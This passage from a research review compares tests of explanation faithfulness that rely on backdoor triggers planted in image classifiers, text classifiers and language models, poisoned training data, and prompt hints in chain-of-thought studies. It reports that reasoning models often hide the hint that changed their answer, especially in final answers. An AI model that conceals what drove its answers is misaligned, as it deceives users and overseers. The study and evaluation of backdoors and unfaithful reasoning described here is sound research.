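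Tan (2025), in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, measured changes in the explanation and the prediction together. The idea is that removing a part of the picture that matters to the prediction should also change the explanation, and removing an unimportant part should leave both alone. The test divides a picture into patches, hides random sets of them 5,000 times, and recomputes the prediction and the explanation each time. With $M_i$ for the patches left visible in copy $i$, $\Delta P_i$ for the change in the model's confidence, and $\rho_i$ for the rank correlation between the old and new explanations, it adds up two maps:

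$$S^{\text{prediction}} = \sum_i (1 - |\Delta P_i|)\, M_i \qquad S^{\text{explanation}} = \sum_i \rho_i\, M_i$$

A patch scores highly on the first map if the prediction tends to change little when the patch is visible, and on the second if the same is true of the explanation. The final score is the rank correlation between the maps. Tan also applied the procedure to the network by removing groups of weights instead of patches.

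With patches removed from handwritten digits, every method except Grad-CAM had an average score above 0.6. On CIFAR-10, LRP's score fell from 0.609 on the digits to −0.012, about the same as random explanations. DeepLIFT, which traces how each neuron's activity differs from its activity on a baseline, had the highest score on CIFAR-10, at 0.351. But it did poorly on ImageNet photographs with a different kind of network, so its CIFAR-10 result doesn't show that it is generally more reliable.

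On ImageNet, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM did well on the test and got relatively high ratings from 21 people. Tan presents this as support for the test, but ratings measure, at best, how plausible an explanation seems. Tan acknowledges that hiding patches creates unfamiliar inputs and hiding weights damages the network, as in removal tests.

A more basic problem is that a faithful explanation sometimes shouldn't change with the prediction. In a linear model, the effect of each pixel is its weight, which is the same for every picture. The input gradient equals those weights, so it stays the same whichever patches are hidden, even when the prediction changes. Tan's test would have no changes in the explanation to match with changes in the prediction, and could give a correct explanation a poor score.

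## Backdoor triggers as the known answer in image classifiers

An experimenter who plants a yellow square as a trigger knows which pixels a saliency map of the stamped photograph should mark. Which explanation method scores best still depends on how the experimenter turns each map into a set of marked pixels, and on whether success means matching the trigger's outline, covering the trigger, or marking enough of it that removing those pixels stops it working.

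### Drawing a box around the brightest region

Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in 36 models trained on ImageNet, using the VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet architectures. Eighteen of the models have a single target label, and their trigger is a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other 18 each have eight target labels, with a separate trigger for each label. These triggers differ in colour, texture or shape. The researchers added triggers to 100 test images and explained the models' outputs on them with seven methods: the input gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM, occlusion, feature ablation and LIME.

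Their program runs an edge detector on each map and draws the smallest rectangle that contains every edge it finds. The overlap score is the intersection over union (IoU) of that rectangle and the one around the trigger.

The program then repairs the image by pasting the original photograph's pixels back inside the rectangle it drew. The recovering rate is the share of repaired images that the model labels correctly. The recovering difference is roughly the share of pixels that still differ from the original after the repair, so a lower value is better.

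The rectangle is a crude measure because one stray bright dot in the corner opposite the trigger stretches it over nearly the whole picture, even if the rest of the map is right. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a single rectangle cannot handle two triggers in the same image.

Some of the backdoors were also weak. In the single-target models, the trigger worked on 82% to 100% of the stamped images. In eight of the models with several targets it worked on fewer than 90%, and in the AlexNet model with differently shaped triggers in the corner it worked on 36%. Lin and colleagues sensibly explained only the images whose label the trigger had changed, but some of their samples seem to have been tiny. For shapes at random positions, every recovering rate is a multiple of one quarter on VGG-16 and of one seventh on ResNet-50, as would happen with samples of four and seven images.

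### Covering the trigger without matching it

Lin and colleagues' main claim is that only one of the seven methods, LIME, can uncover the entire trigger region. Lin and colleagues repeated it in the version they published at KDD, a data-mining conference, in 2021. The detailed results support something narrower. This table counts the models, out of 36, on which each method had the best score, with ties counting for every method involved:

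| Method | Best recovering rate | Best overlap |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 22 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 7 | 10 |
| Input gradient | 6 | 6 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 2 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 2 | 11 |
| Feature ablation | 2 | 2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 4 |

LIME won on 8 of the 18 single-target models and 14 of the 18 models with several targets, 22 in total. On overlap, it won once in each group, and no method was clearly best.

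The two measures disagree because only one of them penalises a box for being too large. Suppose a map leads to a box of 40 by 40 pixels that contains a trigger of 20 by 20. The overlap is poor:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{20 \times 20}{40 \times 40} = \frac{400}{1600} = 0.25$$

A box of 1,600 pixels that contains a whole 400-pixel trigger has an overlap of only 0.25, but pasting the original photograph back into the box removes the entire trigger. The other 1,200 pixels already matched the photograph, so the recovering difference is zero. A box of 16 by 16 pixels inside the same trigger has a higher overlap, 256/400 or 0.64, but leaves 144 trigger pixels in place. A box around an entire picture of 224 by 224 pixels has an overlap of 0.008 and gives a perfect repair.

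LIME often covers the entire trigger but also marks a good deal of the image outside it. On triggers with different shapes in the corner, its recovering rate was 1.00 for all three networks, while its overlap was only 0.17 or 0.18. A box that contains the trigger and has an overlap of 0.18 is more than five times as large as the trigger. Grad-CAM did something similar on ResNet-50, where its blobs covered the trigger completely and its recovering rate averaged more than 0.88. Such large regions may be acceptable for cutting a trigger out of an image, but they show only vaguely what the model relied on.

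LIME also did worse as the trigger grew. Its recovering rate was between 0.86 and 0.98 for squares 20 pixels wide, but between 0.60 and 0.81 for squares 60 pixels wide, where another method always did best. In the models with several targets, Lin and colleagues say that LIME reached 100% for "almost all models", but their table shows this for 10 of the 18.

The trigger's position also affects the scores, for a reason that has little to do with faithfulness. Occlusion and feature ablation cover fixed blocks of the picture, so both do better when the trigger lines up with a block. On VGG-16 with the largest square, occlusion's overlap was 0.54 when the trigger was in the corner and 0.10 when it was placed at random. Lin and colleagues used each method's default settings and note that other settings could give better results. A finer grid would take longer, and feature ablation already took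 more than 75 seconds per map on VGG-16.

### When part of the trigger is enough

Some repairs failed even though the map was nearly right. On an AlexNet model with a small square trigger, the box covered almost all of the trigger, but the few pixels left outside it still produced the target label. On VGG-16, input gradient maps marked only the edges of large square triggers, and repairing the marked area often left the target label unchanged.

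The AlexNet case suggests that the network needed only a small part of the square. If any quarter of a trigger is enough to produce the output, a map that marks only the top left quarter has marked a sufficient part. But its overlap is only 0.25, and repairing the pixels it marks fails to disable the backdoor because the other three quarters remain. Overlap measures agreement with what the experimenter painted, and the recovering rate measures whether the map marked enough to disable the backdoor. Neither directly shows which of the painted pixels the network uses.

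Partial repairs also weaken Lin and colleagues' claim that their test avoids unfamiliar inputs. They correctly reason that the original and stamped photographs both come from the model's training distribution, but a photograph with three quarters of a square on it does not, and the model may respond to it erratically.

### Replacing the highest-ranked pixels

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, proposed a test called BackX that drops the box and works with individual pixels. They began with four requirements for any test of attributions:

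- It should not change the model.
- It should not give the model inputs unlike its training data.
- It should have a correct attribution to compare with.
- Its score should respond to differences between attributions.

Retraining on altered pictures violates the first requirement, and deleting pixels violates the second. Yang and colleagues rated existing tests and their own on all four requirements, and gave their own the highest score, 3.5 out of 4. The requirements are reasonable, but these ratings are not independent evidence for the test because its designers assigned them.

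They make two objections to Lin and colleagues' test. The first is that the change in prediction may not come only from the trigger. This has some force for opaque patches. A square 60 pixels wide hides 7% of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, and if it lands on the harvester's wheels, it removes real evidence for "harvester" while adding the trigger. The second objection is that scores based on regions are insensitive. Two maps with the same outline get the same box, even if they rank the trigger's pixels in opposite orders.

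BackX uses triggers that hide less of the picture. One is a watermark blended into the picture, usually at half strength. For the other, a separate network generates a different, nearly invisible pattern for each picture. The half-strength watermark changed the classifier's label for 99.8% of the ImageNet pictures it was added to, and accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 72.4% to 71.7%. This high rate shows that the trigger is enough to produce the output, but not that the classifier uses all of the trigger.

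To test an attribution, BackX takes the top $k$ per cent of pixels and replaces them with the clean photograph's pixels. With $x$ for the clean image, $x'$ for the stamped one and $S$ for a mask that is 1 at the chosen pixels and 0 elsewhere, the repaired image is

$$\hat{x} = (1 - S)\cdot x' + S \cdot x$$

The attack success rate is the share of repaired images that still get the target label, so lower is better. Trigger recall is the share of the trigger's pixels that the mask includes. If the trigger has 400 pixels and the mask contains 300 of them, recall is 0.75. When the mask and the trigger are the same size, a method cannot raise its recall by marking more of the picture, which is how the 40-by-40 box scored well.

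### Restoring the right label as well as removing the wrong one

The fractional logit change measures how far the repair moves two logits back to their clean values. Let $y$ be the true label and $t$ the target label:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{f_t(\hat{x}) - f_t(x)}{f_t(x') - f_t(x)} \qquad \Delta_y = \frac{f_y(\hat{x}) - f_y(x')}{f_y(x) - f_y(x')}$$

$\Delta_t$ is the share of the trigger's boost to the target label that survives the repair. $\Delta_y$ is the share of the true label's loss that the repair restores. Suppose the clean photograph has logits of 9 for "harvester" and 1 for "tench", and the stamped one has 3 and 11. After a partial repair, the logits are 6 and 3. Then $\Delta_t = (3-1)/(11-1) = 0.2$ and $\Delta_y = (6-3)/(9-3) = 0.5$. The combined score for one image is

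$$\Delta_y^2 + (1 - \Delta_t)^2 = 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89$$

and a complete repair would score 2.

The measure has two parts because a method can suppress "tench" without bringing back "harvester". Yang and colleagues worry in particular that attribution methods resembling adversarial attacks would do this. However, squaring can give a bad repair undeserved credit. If a repair raised the "tench" logit to 21, $\Delta_t$ would be 2 and $(1-2)^2$ would be 1, the same credit as removing the trigger completely.

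Yang and colleagues support the test with two propositions, the first of which concerns unfamiliar inputs. A repaired picture differs from the clean one by no more than the stamped picture does. They conclude that the repaired picture stays within the training distribution if an ordinary model would tolerate a change of that size without changing its label. This conclusion needs an extra assumption, because a model can keep its label on a picture that looks nothing like its training data. They also assume that triggers make only small changes, which is more believable for the invisible patterns than for a half-strength watermark, and they concede that some shift remains. Trigger recall avoids the problem because it requires no repaired picture, but it does not measure how the model responds.

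The second proposition addresses the leak that affected retraining tests, where round gaps could tell a network that wheels had been there. It uses mutual information, written $I$, which is the amount that one thing reveals about another. With $c$ for a class, a standard identity gives

$$I(\hat{x}; c) = I(c; \hat{x} \mid S) + I(S; c) - I(c; S \mid \hat{x})$$

The middle term on the right is the leak, or what the shape of the mask reveals about the class. Yang and colleagues argue that the leak is negligible in BackX because the program fills the gaps with the photograph's own pixels, so the score reflects only the content of the repaired image. This is a good practical argument, since there are no holes for a network to recognise, but the proof is incomplete because the last term must also be close to zero, and a small leak does not guarantee that.

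### The sign of a score and the output it explains

An attribution method's rank on a backdoor test can depend on choices made outside the method, such as how negative scores are treated. Suppose a trigger contains a black pixel. Brightening the pixel would weaken the trigger, so its gradient for the target label is negative. A ranking that keeps the signs therefore puts the pixel near the bottom. Taking absolute values moves it to the top, which is correct if the goal is to find the pixels that matter.

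In Yang and colleagues' experiments, taking absolute values improved the gradient methods on all three image datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Grad-CAM's results hardly changed. Absolute values mattered less for integrated gradients and its relatives, especially on datasets with darker images.

Results also depend on whether a method explains the target label's logit or its probability. Grad-CAM and a related method did better when they explained probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients along a path did better with logits. For the gradient methods, the effect on attack success rate varied, but logits gave better trigger recall. These differences shrank as the number of classes grew.

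Yang and colleagues then used these results to choose a set-up for each family of methods in the main comparison. This gives every family a good chance, but the same benchmark both selected the settings and scored the methods. Someone who uses the defaults of a software package may see a different ranking. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the integration methods explained logits (main text) or probabilities (appendix).

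The comparison covered nine methods in three families. Grad-CAM and FullGrad, which adds in gradients from the network's constant terms, produce coarse maps. The gradient family consists of the input gradient, SmoothGrad and guided Grad-CAM. The integration family consists of integrated gradients and three variants that use other baselines or paths. The gradient and integration families generally beat the coarse maps. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10, while integration methods did best on the traffic signs and were more consistent across the collections. SmoothGrad and AGI, a variant of integrated gradients, were the best at locating important pixels, but AGI's results were less stable because it picks classes at random during its calculation.

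All nine methods were better at lowering the target label's logit than at restoring the true label's. A test that checked only whether the model had stopped predicting "tench" would therefore overrate them. Yang and colleagues left ImageNet out of the experiment with invisible triggers because, on large images, these triggers were so fragile that even a random attribution could remove them.

BackX cannot settle whether Lin and colleagues were right about LIME, because Yang and colleagues left out LIME, SHAP and occlusion. They did so because earlier papers had found such methods unreliable and because the methods are slow. The first reason is odd, since BackX is meant to test reliability. The two experiments share three methods and agree on one comparison, that Guided Grad-CAM located triggers better than Grad-CAM. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, Guided Grad-CAM's overlap was 73% higher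 on average.

### Random deletion can beat every explanation

Security researchers turned to backdoors after seeing removal tests fail. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a vulnerability detector for program code that classified a short snippet as vulnerable with complete confidence. Deleting the 20% of the snippet's words and symbols that the input gradient ranked highest lowered the model's score by 72.33 percentage points, and deleting the 20% that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered it by 72.39 points. Deleting 20% at random lowered it more, by 88.13 points.

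When He and colleagues deleted 10% of each CIFAR-10 photograph, random deletion lowered the label's probability by 64.58 points on average, more than deletion guided by any of ten explanation methods. The best of these, the input gradient, lowered it by 53.11 points. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, random deletion lowered the probability by 67.35 points, and only the input gradient beat it, by about one point. He and colleagues call this pattern random dominance. It did not occur on handwritten digits, where random deletion lowered the probability by 1.02 points and occlusion lowered it by 75.71.

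A random choice cannot be a faithful explanation, so the test must be measuring something else. He and colleagues blame unfamiliar inputs, which they checked for with a detection program. The program flagged 10% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures, 64% of those with pixels deleted, and 99.99% of the pictures made by pasting the top-ranked pixels onto a black background. LIME ranks whole patches, so it tends to leave a few large gaps instead of scattered holes. This may be why it had the smallest drop on CIFAR-10, 27.15 points.

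In code and malware detection, a large drop in the model's score after deleting words from a vulnerable snippet is also weak evidence that those words were the important ones. A snippet is vulnerable because several pieces occur together, so deleting almost any of them can make it look normal, whereas deletion rarely makes normal code look suspicious.

### Following a backdoor as it forms

As an alternative, He and colleagues designed three trend tests, in which they change the model or the trigger in steps and check whether the explanation changes accordingly.

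The evolving-model-with-backdoor test starts from a clean network and trains a backdoor into it, saving a copy of the network at intervals. For each copy, the researchers record the probability of the target label on a stamped picture, and the share of the trigger that appears among the explanation's top 10% of pixels. If the explanation is faithful, the second number should rise as the backdoor takes hold. With $P$ for the series of probabilities and $C$ for the series of trigger shares, the score is the ordinary correlation between them:

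$$\rho = \frac{\text{cov}(P, C)}{\sigma_P\, \sigma_C}$$

In one example on a ResNet-18 network, the correlation was 0.979 for the input gradient and 0.607 for LIME.

The partial-trigger test uses a single backdoored network. The researchers stamp a picture with 10% of the trigger, then 20%, and so on up to the whole trigger. Again, they compare the target label's probability with the share of the trigger that the explanation marks. In their example, integrated gradients scored 0.948 and the input gradient scored −0.880. The negative score means that the input gradient's maps marked less of the trigger as the trigger grew and the probability rose. This test also shows how much of the trigger the network needs, which Lin and colleagues' test did not show.

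The evolving-model test needs no backdoor. It compares how much an ordinary network's training error changes between copies saved during training with how much the explanation changes. In the example, the input gradient scored 0.814 and a version of SHAP scored 0.286. The test's assumption is the weakest of the three, because a map could stabilise along with the network and still mark the wrong pixels. The checks that randomise a network's weights have the same limitation.

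The input gradient's scores of 0.979 and −0.880 show how little a single example settles. He and colleagues averaged the three tests and looked for methods that did well on all of them. The most consistent were integrated gradients and a variant that averages the squares of integrated gradients over many noisy copies of the input. These are their average correlations:

| Data | Integrated gradients | Squared variant |
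|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Film reviews | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Vulnerable code | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Occlusion also did well on pictures, scoring 0.75 on the digits and 0.71 on CIFAR-10. For film reviews, the trigger was the sentence "I have watched this movie last year." at the end of a review. For a detector of malicious PDF files, the trigger was a combination of 4 of the file's 135 features. The plain input gradient scored highest on that detector, at 0.66, while integrated gradients did poorly. On a network that outlines objects in photographs, integrated gradients scored highest, at 0.68.

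He and colleagues say that the squared variant achieves high faithfulness in every setting, but its scores on film reviews and vulnerable code are correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, which they class as small on their own scale. They also found that results depended more on the complexity of the data than on the size of the network.

### What a high correlation leaves out

A correlation does not measure how much of the trigger the explanation finds. Suppose the target label's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9, and an explanation marks 2%, 6% and 10% of the trigger. The correlation is 1, although the explanation never marks more than 10% of the trigger. An explanation that marks 0%, 95% and 95% would score lower.

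Each curve also has few points, because He and colleagues saved between 5 and 11 copies of each network for the tests that follow training. With five points, two unrelated series of random numbers correlate above 0.5 about one time in five, and series that both tend to rise will do so more often. Averaging over many pictures doesn't fully solve this, because every picture is tested on the same few copies of the network.

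He and colleagues excluded any copy that departed far from the expected trend and used a neighbouring one instead. They say this was rare and corrected for unstable training. They also spaced the copies so that the known curve matched the curve they had assumed. These choices make sudden, unexpected changes in the network less likely to appear, and such changes would have been a good test of whether an explanation could follow them.

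He and colleagues checked their ranking against a different kind of known answer. They trained a classifier on images of aeroplanes in front of a coast and cats in a bedroom. It was right about 90% of the time when it saw only the background and 58% when it saw only the object, so it relied mainly on the background. On this network, the squared variant ranked above integrated gradients in the trend tests, and its maps also matched the background better, with a similarity of 0.81 compared with 0.25. This is encouraging, but it confirms the order of only two methods on one model.

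The trend tests and the repair test give opposite results for LIME. It had the best recovering rate on most of Lin and colleagues' models, but it was one of the two worst methods in the trend tests on Tiny ImageNet. The size of the trigger may explain much of this difference. He and colleagues used a white square of 8 by 8 pixels, while Lin and colleagues' smallest trigger was 20 by 20. If LIME divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 70 patches, the number He and colleagues found sufficient on CIFAR-10, the average patch has about 717 pixels, 11 times as many as the small square. LIME then marks the whole trigger or none of it, so its score cannot rise gradually with the probability. Marking too large an area is no disadvantage in the repair test, which only measures whether the trigger is gone.

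### Marks that stand out anyway

In all of these tests, an explanation scores well if it marks the trigger, but a map may mark a bright square only because the square is bright. *Feature salience* (2026) tested this by adding a watermark to pictures of cats and dogs. In one set-up the watermark predicted the label during training, in another it appeared equally often with both labels, and in a third it was absent from the training pictures. All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three. The raw pictures and a simple edge filter, neither of which involves a model, gave much the same distribution of importance scores.

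Any score based on overlap with a visible trigger may partly reflect how conspicuous the trigger is. Lin and colleagues report no maps of the stamped photographs from networks without a backdoor, so the conspicuousness of the square may account for some of the overlap they measured. An experimenter can correct for this by explaining the same stamped picture on a clean network and counting only the difference. The evolving-model-with-backdoor test comes close to doing this, because its first saved copy is the clean network. If a map already marks the square on that copy, the marking can't increase much in later copies, so the map gets a low correlation.

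White squares may favour some methods. Integrated gradients multiplies a gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, and a white pixel is as far as possible from a black baseline. In the partial-trigger test, adding more white pixels could therefore raise the method's score for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. When He and colleagues tried other trigger patterns and numbers of triggers, they found similar rankings. However, they recommend simple triggers with a fixed position and size, which are the easiest to spot.

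When Yang and colleagues made their watermark more visible, trigger recall did not improve, which is hard to explain if maps merely highlight whatever stands out. A watermark may also affect the output of a network trained without watermarks, in which case a map that marks it would be partly right. *Feature salience* still shows, at least for the five methods it tested, that highlighting a trigger does not prove that the network relies on it.

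### Tracing the backdoor to its training images

Some newer work uses backdoor triggers to test explanations that name the training examples behind a prediction instead of the pixels. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) gave each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 its own 3-by-3 pattern of black and white pixels, stamped the patterns on some training pictures, and relabelled those pictures as the next class in the list. These poisoned pictures made up 1% of the training set, or 50 per class. For a new stamped picture, the correct answer is the set of poisoned training pictures with the same pattern, and the paper's own method found nearly all of them.

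This reference avoids the question of how to divide credit among the trigger's pixels, because a training image is either poisoned or not. It is still ambiguous, because a network might have learned the backdoor just as well from half of the poisoned images. The choice of which output to explain matters here too. In a similar experiment on a language model, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) scored one method's ranking of training examples on a scale where 1 is perfect. The ranking scored 0.872 when the method explained the logit of the answer, but 0.481 when it explained the loss on the response.

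## Planted cues in text classifiers and language models

In text, the planted cue is usually a word or a rule about words, so an experimenter can compare it with an explanation word by word. The experimenter can plant the cue in the weights through training, as with the yellow square. With a language model, the experimenter can also put a hint in the prompt, without changing the weights, and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

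### Changing the labels but not the text

Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), in *Data Staining*, trained classifiers to make a systematic mistake. In their example, every training review that mentions cotton candy is labeled "positive", whatever the reviewer thought. A classifier trained on those labels will label "This cotton candy ruined my day" as positive, and a faithful explanation should attribute that prediction to the mention of cotton candy. Only the labels change, so the model never receives unnatural text.

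In the experiments, the stain was a rule about two random words. All training reviews that contained both words got whichever label was rarer, and the other reviews kept their original labels. The researchers stained collections of film, phone and book reviews, each with 50,000 to 555,317 reviews, and trained five types of classifier on them, from logistic regression to a neural network. They kept a classifier only if it agreed with the rule on at least 90% of the reviews that contained both words.

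They then explained the models' predictions on test reviews whose labels the rule had flipped, and measured recall, the share of the two planted words that appeared among an explanation's top-ranked words. They compared LIME, SHAP and a greedy method that removes the words whose absence changes the output most. No method was best in every case, but the greedy one was best or close to best in most. It did worse on decision trees, and SHAP did badly on one family of tree-based models. The greedy method's success surprised Sippy and colleagues, because it ignores interactions between words and the stain depends on one. The result is less surprising if the method scores each word by deleting it alone. The stain needs both words, so deleting either one switches it off and both get high scores. Such a method would miss both words if either one were enough, as with "terrible" and "awful".

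Agreement with the rule shows that a classifier behaves as intended, but not that it uses the intended words. If "cotton" almost always appears next to "candy", the classifier might rely on "candy" alone, and an explanation that named only "candy" would be correct but get half the score. The researchers could check this for logistic regression and decision trees, whose internal importances matched the stain perfectly. For the other models, they recommend averaging over many random stains, because one method is unlikely to be penalized by chance every time. Averaging does not remove bias, however, because a faithful method that names the substitute word whenever the classifier uses it will still lose points on average.

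### Invented words as shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, reduced the problem of substitutes by inventing new words. They added tokens such as "#0" and "#1" to a model's vocabulary, inserted them into copies of real texts, and set the labels of the copies by one of three rules:

- **Single token:** "#0" makes the label 0, and "#1" makes it 1.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens set the label, but only if another special token is also in the text.
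- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are in the text, and whichever comes first sets the label.

The copies made each training set 20% larger. For the two rules that need a pair of tokens, the researchers also put single tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so one token alone did not reliably predict the label.

To check that the models used the shortcut, they were tested on texts in which only the shortcut predicted the label. Models trained with the shortcut got at least 99.7% right, while models trained without it got 50%, no better than guessing. On ordinary texts, the shortcut models were on average no more than 0.6 percentage points less accurate than the others.

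The score was precision, the share of the shortcut's tokens that a method ranked at the very top. If the shortcut has two tokens, only the top two places count. The researchers tested BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a text one word at a time. These are the results on full-length film reviews, with the better-performing settings for integrated gradients and LIME:

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered |
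|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

On the LSTM, all four methods found the single token every time, so a test with only that shortcut would have missed their differences. The plain gradient was the best method on BERT but found only about half the tokens of the two-token shortcuts on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its architecture lets signals skip layers. They trained and tested each model only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

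The settings used for a method mattered as much as the choice of method. The gradient for a word is a list of numbers, one for each dimension of its embedding, and a researcher has to turn that list into one score. On BERT, using the list's overall magnitude gave precisions of 0.87 or more across all the data, while using its mean gave between 0.34 and 0.46, presumably because positive and negative numbers cancel out. For integrated gradients on short film reviews with the ordered pair, precision ranged from 0.10 to 0.71, depending on the baseline and on whether the method explained logits or probabilities.

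Invented tokens stand out in text like a bright square on a photograph, but the low scores on BERT suggest that explanation methods did not mark them just because they stood out.

A precision of 0.5 is also hard to interpret. In the token-in-context shortcut, the extra token switches the rule on, but it is the same for both labels. An explanation of why the model chose 1 rather than 0 could reasonably mark "#1" alone, while an explanation of why the model disregarded the rest of the review would need to mark both tokens. The test requires both by definition. In the ordered pair, even a perfect score means only that the method marked the right two tokens, since highlighting cannot express their order.

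### Using explanations to detect a backdoor

A language model used as a classifier can write a reason for the label it chooses. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) planted backdoors in two such models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters. The triggers included the meaningless word "cf" and an out-of-place sentence about watching a 3D film. Across five classification tasks, the triggers produced the target label at least 98.7% of the time.

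This is not a test of whether the explanations are faithful, because the researchers never score them against the trigger. They use the explanations to detect that a backdoor has been activated, on behalf of someone who doesn't know what the trigger is. The model gives a label and a one-sentence summary, and a program measures how poorly the summary matches the input:

$$D(x) = 1 - \max\{G_{\text{words}},\; G_{\text{clause}}\}$$

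$G_{\text{words}}$ is the share of the summary's content words that occur in the input, and $G_{\text{clause}}$ is the summary's highest similarity to any single clause of the input. The program flags a text if $D$ is unusually high compared with 256 clean examples.

On four of the five tasks, a text with a trigger had at least a 98% chance of getting a higher $D$ than a clean text. The weakest result was 75%, for news articles with one kind of trigger sentence on Qwen, where about half of the attacks got through. The same trigger was easy to detect on Mistral.

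An explanation can help detect a backdoor just by looking different when the trigger is present, but to be faithful it has to name the trigger. A summary that repeated the trigger sentence would help identify the real cause, but all its words would come from the input, so $D$ would be zero and the program would not flag the text. The program works because the poisoned models write summaries that don't fit the text, and those summaries don't accurately explain the decision either. Liu and Zou's results are therefore evidence that explanations can help an auditor, but not that they are faithful. Much of the signal also disappears if the attacker trains the model to write summaries that fit the text.

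### Putting a hint in the prompt

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. "Reasoning models" are language models whose training encourages long chains of thought. This text can look like an explanation of the answer, and *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way to make models interpretable.

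Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the main test of this idea to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). Turpin and colleagues added biasing cues to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers to the example questions. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention the cues. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* is otherwise critical of this literature, but it accepts that the experiment refutes the naive view that the reasoning follows from the question and the answer follows from the reasoning alone.

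Current versions of the test work like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

If the hint changes 30 answers out of 100, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 21 of those 30 cases, the score is 21/30, or 70%. The other 70 cases are excluded because the hint didn't change the answer, so there was no influence to acknowledge.

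### How often models disclose the hint

Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The text hints changed 10,276 answers. He scored the reasoning in two ways. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Separately, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor", and three other language models voted on the cases where it found none.

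| Model | Word search, then vote | Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
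| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

The choice of scoring changes the results a good deal. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under one procedure and seventh under the other, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think rises from ninth to third, although Young describes the relative rankings as stable. The scores differed most for the professor hint, which Sonnet 4 counted as acknowledged in 53.9% of cases, compared with 97.3% under the other procedure. A passage can easily mention the professor without saying that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

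DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% in the earlier experiment. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge was more lenient, and that the model may have changed. A model's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the wording of the hints and the instructions to the judge. Model size was also a poor predictor of the score, since the two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

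How often models acknowledged a hint in their reasoning depended heavily on the kind of hint. With Sonnet 4 as judge, they acknowledged 35.5% of the influential hints about their own supposed earlier answers, compared with 77.7% of those about what an automatic grader expected and 79.4% of those that came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Young suggests that training may encourage models to flag rule-breaking. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it because it did not vary the training.

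Young also searched separately for telltale words in the reasoning and in the final answer shown to the user. On average, they appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this systematic suppression, a stronger claim than the evidence supports, because a short reply to a multiple-choice question may leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Still, someone who sees only the final answer usually won't learn that a hint changed it.

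### Checking that the hint changed the answer

Young asked each question once without a hint and once with each hint. A model that sometimes answers B and sometimes C might have switched to C on a second attempt even without a hint, in which case its reasoning would have left out no influence from the hint.

Repeated runs show how often a model would have given the hinted answer without the hint. For *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), researchers ran two small models on each of 800 questions, 500 times without a hint and 500 times with each of three hints. Suppose a model answers C in 20% of runs without a hint and in 80% of runs with a hint that points to C. If the hint never turns the model away from C, a quarter of the C answers given with the hint would have occurred anyway, but no one can tell from a single run whether its answer is one of them.

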